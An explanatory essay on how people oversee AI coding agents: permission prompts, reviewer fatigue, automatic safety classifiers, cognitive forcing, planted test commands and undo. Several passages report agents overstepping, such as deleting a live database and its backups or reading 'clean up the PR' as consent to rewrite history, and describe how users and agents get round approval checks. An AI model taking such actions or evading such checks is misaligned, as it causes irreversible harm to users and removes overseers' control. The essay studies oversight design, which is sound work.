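Handgun waiting periods are a test of a longer delay against a much more serious harm. Some American states make buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before receiving a handgun. Unlike a prompt, this delay doesn't depend on the buyer reading anything.

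Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared changes in gun deaths between states with and without waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%, though the suicide result was less consistent. A federal law imposed waiting periods on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. When they analyzed this change alone, they again estimated a 17% reduction in gun homicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly.

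The 17% estimate is at the optimistic end, as other researchers have found much smaller effects on homicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found no statistically significant change in homicides, although gun suicides fell by 2% to 5%. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that gun homicides fell by about 1%, with a plausible range from a 13% reduction to a 14% increase. Andrew Morral of the research organisation RAND told Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds research on gun policy, that the evidence for reductions in both gun suicide and total homicide was "moderate".

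The evidence is more consistent for suicide, where the person harmed is the buyer. In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12%, and find that longer waits have larger effects. They attribute this to suicidal crises that pass before the buyer has a gun. Koenig and Schindler (2023) provide more useful evidence on harm to others in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*. During a national surge in demand for guns in 2012 and 2013, handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays, probably because fewer impulsive customers bought one. Homicide rates were also about 2% lower in those states, mainly because there were fewer impulsive assaults.

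An AI company could impose a delay like this by making users wait before an agent carries out certain plans. The dismissed administrator might benefit from it on the evening he loses his job, when he is furious and hasn't thought about prison, but if he has been planning for a month, he will submit the request earlier.

Suppose that 30% of harmful requests are impulsive and that half of the remaining impulses pass every two hours. A one-hour delay would stop about 29% of the impulsive requests, or 9% of all harmful ones. A 12-hour delay would stop 98% of the impulsive requests but still only about 30% of the total, because a delay has no effect on planned ones. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many harmful requests to AI systems are impulsive. Depending on that share, the same delay could be very useful or nearly worthless.

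The delay also doesn't depend on the user reviewing anything. If the problem is a passing impulse, a company could hold the plan overnight instead of showing the user 20 videos.

### Ways round the gate

People also avoid friction by going somewhere else. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises research by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. Buyers closer to the border could more easily get a gun without waiting.

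Users of coding agents can avoid review steps by changing their settings. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% of users had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again", and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

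Some of the standing rules permit almost anything. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which in practice gives the agent much the same freedom. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

These figures show that many users who dislike a permission prompt remove the prompt rather than drop the request. Writing a rule to do this isn't necessarily careless, since it is sensible to let an agent run the same harmless test a hundred times.

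One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that permission prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Others gave blanket approval for most work but kept passwords or sensitive code off-limits.

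Letting users write their own rules may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues summarise a part of Yan's experiment in which participants set rules in advance for different kinds of consequence. Participants chose "ask" for most kinds, which sent those decisions back to permission prompts. This group stopped less overreach than the groups that relied on individual approval or automated review.

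Avoiding the review puts a limit on how much it can deter. If F is the time and effort of the easiest way round, a user goes ahead when

B > the smaller of C and F.

Suppose it takes ten minutes to change a setting or install another agent that doesn't require the videos. The hour-long rule then deters only requests worth less than ten minutes of the user's time. A two-hour review would deter nobody else, but it would give more people a reason to look for the setting. Most users also need to make the change only once. After that, even the shopper can make her request with no extra effort, and the developer has lost a review that might have caught her mistake.

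A company can raise F by taking the choice away from the user. Anthropic's automatic classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and organisations can add their own rules. But Anthropic also says that a user who wants to take one of these actions can switch to another mode or run the command himself. If the administrator's login still works, F is a few seconds, because he can type `terraform destroy` without an agent.

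## Where should limited human attention be spent?

The developer with the school website answers about forty prompts on an ordinary day. She could spend ten minutes reviewing a `terraform destroy` request, but doing the same for every prompt would take nearly seven hours. Someone has to decide which requests reach her and how she should examine them.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who gets worse as requests add up. A guard, which is software that screens an agent's actions, gives each action a risk score. It allows those that score below a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Her reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when one reaches her:

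max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)).

Load is the number of requests the reviewer has reviewed so far, and C is her capacity. If C is 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The share she stops then falls by two percentage points with each further request, reaching 50% at a load of 50 and levelling off at 20% from a load of 65.

Turan applied this model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan had labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

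| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers that got through at that share | Dangers that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer did better when she saw fewer requests. The guard let some dangerous actions through without her review, but it also spared her from reviewing many safe ones, so more of the dangerous ones reached her while she was still alert.

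Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. The finding that more escalation can be less safe follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges.

Sending the reviewer fewer requests also helps only if the guard picks them better than chance, so that the ones it holds back are mostly safe. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list and the guard escalates a random 64% of it. By the same formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would stop about 41% of the dangers, compared with 48% if she saw everything.

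To avoid missing any dangerous action, Turan's guard had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. The right answers were also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in different roles, it called 87 of them safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as a "cautious" one.

Turan's model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every danger, but Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If we multiply every reliability in the model by 0.17, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops about 10% of the dangers at the best setting and 7% when she sees everything. At that level, cutting the number of prompts helps little unless the remaining ones also become easier to judge or the software can block dangerous actions itself. Turan's guard could only allow an action or escalate it.

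### Leaving the routine to software

Anthropic's automatic classifier can block actions, and it handles most of those that would otherwise need a person's approval, so people can concentrate on rare, irreversible decisions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the classifier, already the default in Claude Code, would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% under the classifier. A model scored severity from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, such as leaking a company's entire source code. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

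This was not a randomised trial, and the percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all six in each mode. If they flagged 95 manual sessions in total and 250 of the others, 6.3% and 2.4% of the flagged sessions would contain serious harm, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

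Another reason to save people's attention for irreversible actions is that they are rare. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible. If a reviewer saw only those, she would do about 25 careful reviews for every 3,000 actions. Dangerous prompts would also be more common, and people are better at finding what they are looking for when it turns up more often. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and all the dangerous ones are irreversible, then one in eight of her prompts would be dangerous.

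But the classifier missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

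The developer's approved plan ends with removing duplicates, and the classifier could mistake that step for consent in the same way. It also can't see what is in her state file, because Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's commands from it, partly so that hidden instructions in a file can't influence it. The classifier's default rule against `terraform destroy` would probably still stop the command.

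When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If it asks the developer, she faces the same question as before. She has answered fewer prompts that day, but she still doesn't know that the state file lists her live database. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure and advises users to review such changes themselves. But unless somebody also gives her better information, this is the decision she is most likely to get wrong.

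Anthropic now gives the classifier the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, so the classifier can take into account what the command would erase. A list drawn from the state file would do the same for `terraform destroy`, and the developer could read it too.

### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues raise the irony of automation against supervision from a distance. If software handles the ordinary decisions, the hardest ones reach somebody who is out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues want AI developers and employers to design the work around the reviewer's limits. Among their proposals are:

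a. Before seeing the agent's recommendation, the reviewer records her own view. At important moments she also answers a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

b. The employer plants known errors in the agent's output. If she misses one, she takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.

c. Reviewers rotate between tasks and share long or high-stakes jobs, so that nobody has to keep watch for too long.

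d. Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

e. The person who approves the agent's work doesn't benefit from its approval, and the employer doesn't reward sheer volume.

They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know their employer times them may also game the measure, for example by leaving each prompt open for a minute while they read their email. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

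The strongest argument against adding all this to every prompt is the time it would take. A 30-second question would add 20 minutes across the developer's forty prompts, and many users already switch prompts off. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the classifier because its engineers were growing tired of permission prompts and bypassing the checks entirely. It also reports that business users who adopted the classifier complete about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

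Mitchell and colleagues reply to two other objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while they keep track of a plan with many steps. The second is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this would depend on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training AI on tired reviewers' approvals could make oversight worse.

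The two approaches overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. Anthropic wants people to keep the high-stakes decisions. The remaining dispute is whether someone who sees only the exceptions can stay good at judging them. Settling it would require following reviewers for months and comparing those who see only exceptions with those who also do some of the routine work.

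### A quiz before approval

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that people review only a small number of AI decisions, but in a demanding way. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) imagined companies run by AI systems that think and decide much faster than people. He proposed that they keep themselves on a "leash" by asking a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone.

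The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK". The AI might first have to teach her the background, and perhaps quiz her to check that she understood it.

Schulman presented this as a preliminary idea with serious flaws. Approval slows things down, so there would be a lot of pressure to drop it. He was more worried that regulators would use the requirement to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do. He compared this to the New York subway, where trains still have conductors because, he said, their union lobbied for them.

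A quiz could stop a reviewer from approving a plan by reflex, but its value depends on where the answers come from. If the agent wrongly believes that Terraform's list contains only duplicates, it might ask the developer, "What will this command remove?" She would answer "the duplicates", and the agent would mark her correct. A question whose answer comes from the state file, such as how many databases the command will delete, would expose the mistake.

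The model also has to identify which actions are consequential. In the developer's case, a simple rule about deletions would be enough. It is harder to write a rule that picks out the one email in a hundred that will make the school lose a student.

### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Plan review takes far less attention than permission prompts because one decision can replace dozens. Users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't show that they catch more danger. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants distrusted good and flawed plans about equally.

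Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review as another way to reduce the number of decisions. The agent completes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together. The reviewer can see how related actions fit together, as she can in a plan, but she is looking at what the agent actually did. This suits changes that take effect only after approval, such as edits to a draft copy of the website. It would not protect the live database from deletion, because the agent would delete it before she saw the batch.

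### Making people judge first

Designers can also try to get people to think more about each decision. One approach, called cognitive forcing, interrupts quick acceptance, for example by withholding the AI's suggestion until the person has committed to an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is an influential early test. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, some used one of several forcing designs, and others worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

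| | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing designs more than tripled the share of questions people answered correctly, without measurably reducing overall accuracy. But people without AI still did much better on those questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's wrong answers. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations.

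A newer trial, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), tested more directly whether it matters when people see the AI's recommendation. In it, 240 trainee teachers read short classroom scenarios and chose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. One group answered, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation before answering. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

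When the advice was misleading, 53.5% of final answers were right among people who judged before seeing it, compared with 37.3% among people who saw it first. This large gain brought accuracy back to roughly the level of a third group that had no AI. When the advice was sound, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first.

Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal study, too, the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong rose clearly only among people who do enjoy it.

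Questions asked after people have seen the AI's work have been less successful. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants rated the plan and the draft before they answered a question, and no question reliably worked better than clicking "Proceed". Those asked to identify the assumptions behind a step accepted faulty plans less often than those asked to imagine a step failing. But after adjusting for differences between participants, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate judgements than no question. Participants thought the question about a failing step was more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked.

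The trainee teachers could judge first because each scenario contained the evidence they needed. The developer would have to open the state file to get that evidence. If she only writes down what she expects `terraform destroy` to remove, she will write "the old servers", repeating her mistake. But software could compare her answer with the state file and point out that the live database is also listed. This would take her perhaps a minute, which is reasonable for a deletion but far too long for creating a folder.

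### Planting dangers on purpose

Airport software adds fake weapons to X-rays of bags. According to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020), this exposes screeners to more threats than they would otherwise see and lets their employer monitor how many they find. The paper cites earlier research in which the technique improved vigilance and detection. Its own contribution is a method for placing a three-dimensional threat convincingly among the contents of a scanned bag.

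Planted commands need to be realistic for coding agents too. If they look out of place, a reviewer can learn to spot the tests without getting better at spotting danger. Planting them is technically easier, because the software can change the text of a prompt without running anything, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

Measuring one person's catch rate this way takes time. Suppose the developer's software plants one dangerous command in every 50 prompts and she reviews 40 prompts a day. She would see ten planted commands in about two and a half weeks. If she stopped five, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. An employer could pool a team's results to find out whether its approval gate works, but would need months of data to rank individual reviewers fairly.

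Planted items can also teach reviewers, if they find out straight away what they missed. But the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that practice helps mainly with the kinds of danger it includes. A test that the developer can pass by reading the prompt won't teach her to open the state file. To teach that, the software would have to plant something harmful in a practice copy of the file and leave the prompt looking ordinary.

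### Interrupting the agent while it works

Many experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that new Claude Code users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%, according to the software company Cosmic's account of the study. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

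These users may be directing their attention more wisely, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves each action can object by clicking "no", so she has less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit a preference they already had.

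The most common reasons for interrupting an agent don't suggest that people were mainly catching danger. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that the user supplied missing technical context in 32% of cases, the agent seemed slow or stuck in 17%, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Supplying context can still prevent harm. If the developer had interrupted to say that the state file came from her live system, she would have saved her database.

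The agent also stops by itself, much as Schulman wanted. On the most complex tasks, it paused to ask a question in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of its questions were about vague requests. Like the previews that Grace discusses, these questions help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

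A user also needs time to interrupt an agent. If she watches it edit twenty files, she can stop it after the third and lose little, but `terraform destroy` may delete something important before she has read the first lines of its output. Mackworth found that attention fades during a long watch.

### Undo instead of approval

If people can reverse an action, they may not need to approve it. Anthropic's classifier doesn't check an agent's edits to files inside the user's project, because version control software lets the user inspect and reverse the changes later.

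Repairing mistakes afterward instead of reviewing every edit can save a lot of attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, and two are harmful and take 20 minutes each to repair. Reviewing every edit for five seconds takes 83 minutes, while repairing both mistakes takes 40, so the review would take more time than it saved even if the reviewer caught both.

The comparison changes when the damage is permanent or spreads before anyone notices. Nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that former students have already read. Recovery is also unreliable if the agent can delete the backups or other resources needed for it. For example, Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted his automatic backups along with his database.

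Designers can make more actions reversible. A cloud service could keep a deleted database for 30 days before erasing it. The developer would probably notice the loss within hours, when students could no longer open their homework, and she could restore everything that afternoon. But 30 days might not be long enough to save the former students' certificates, because nobody would notice they were missing until an employer asked for one.
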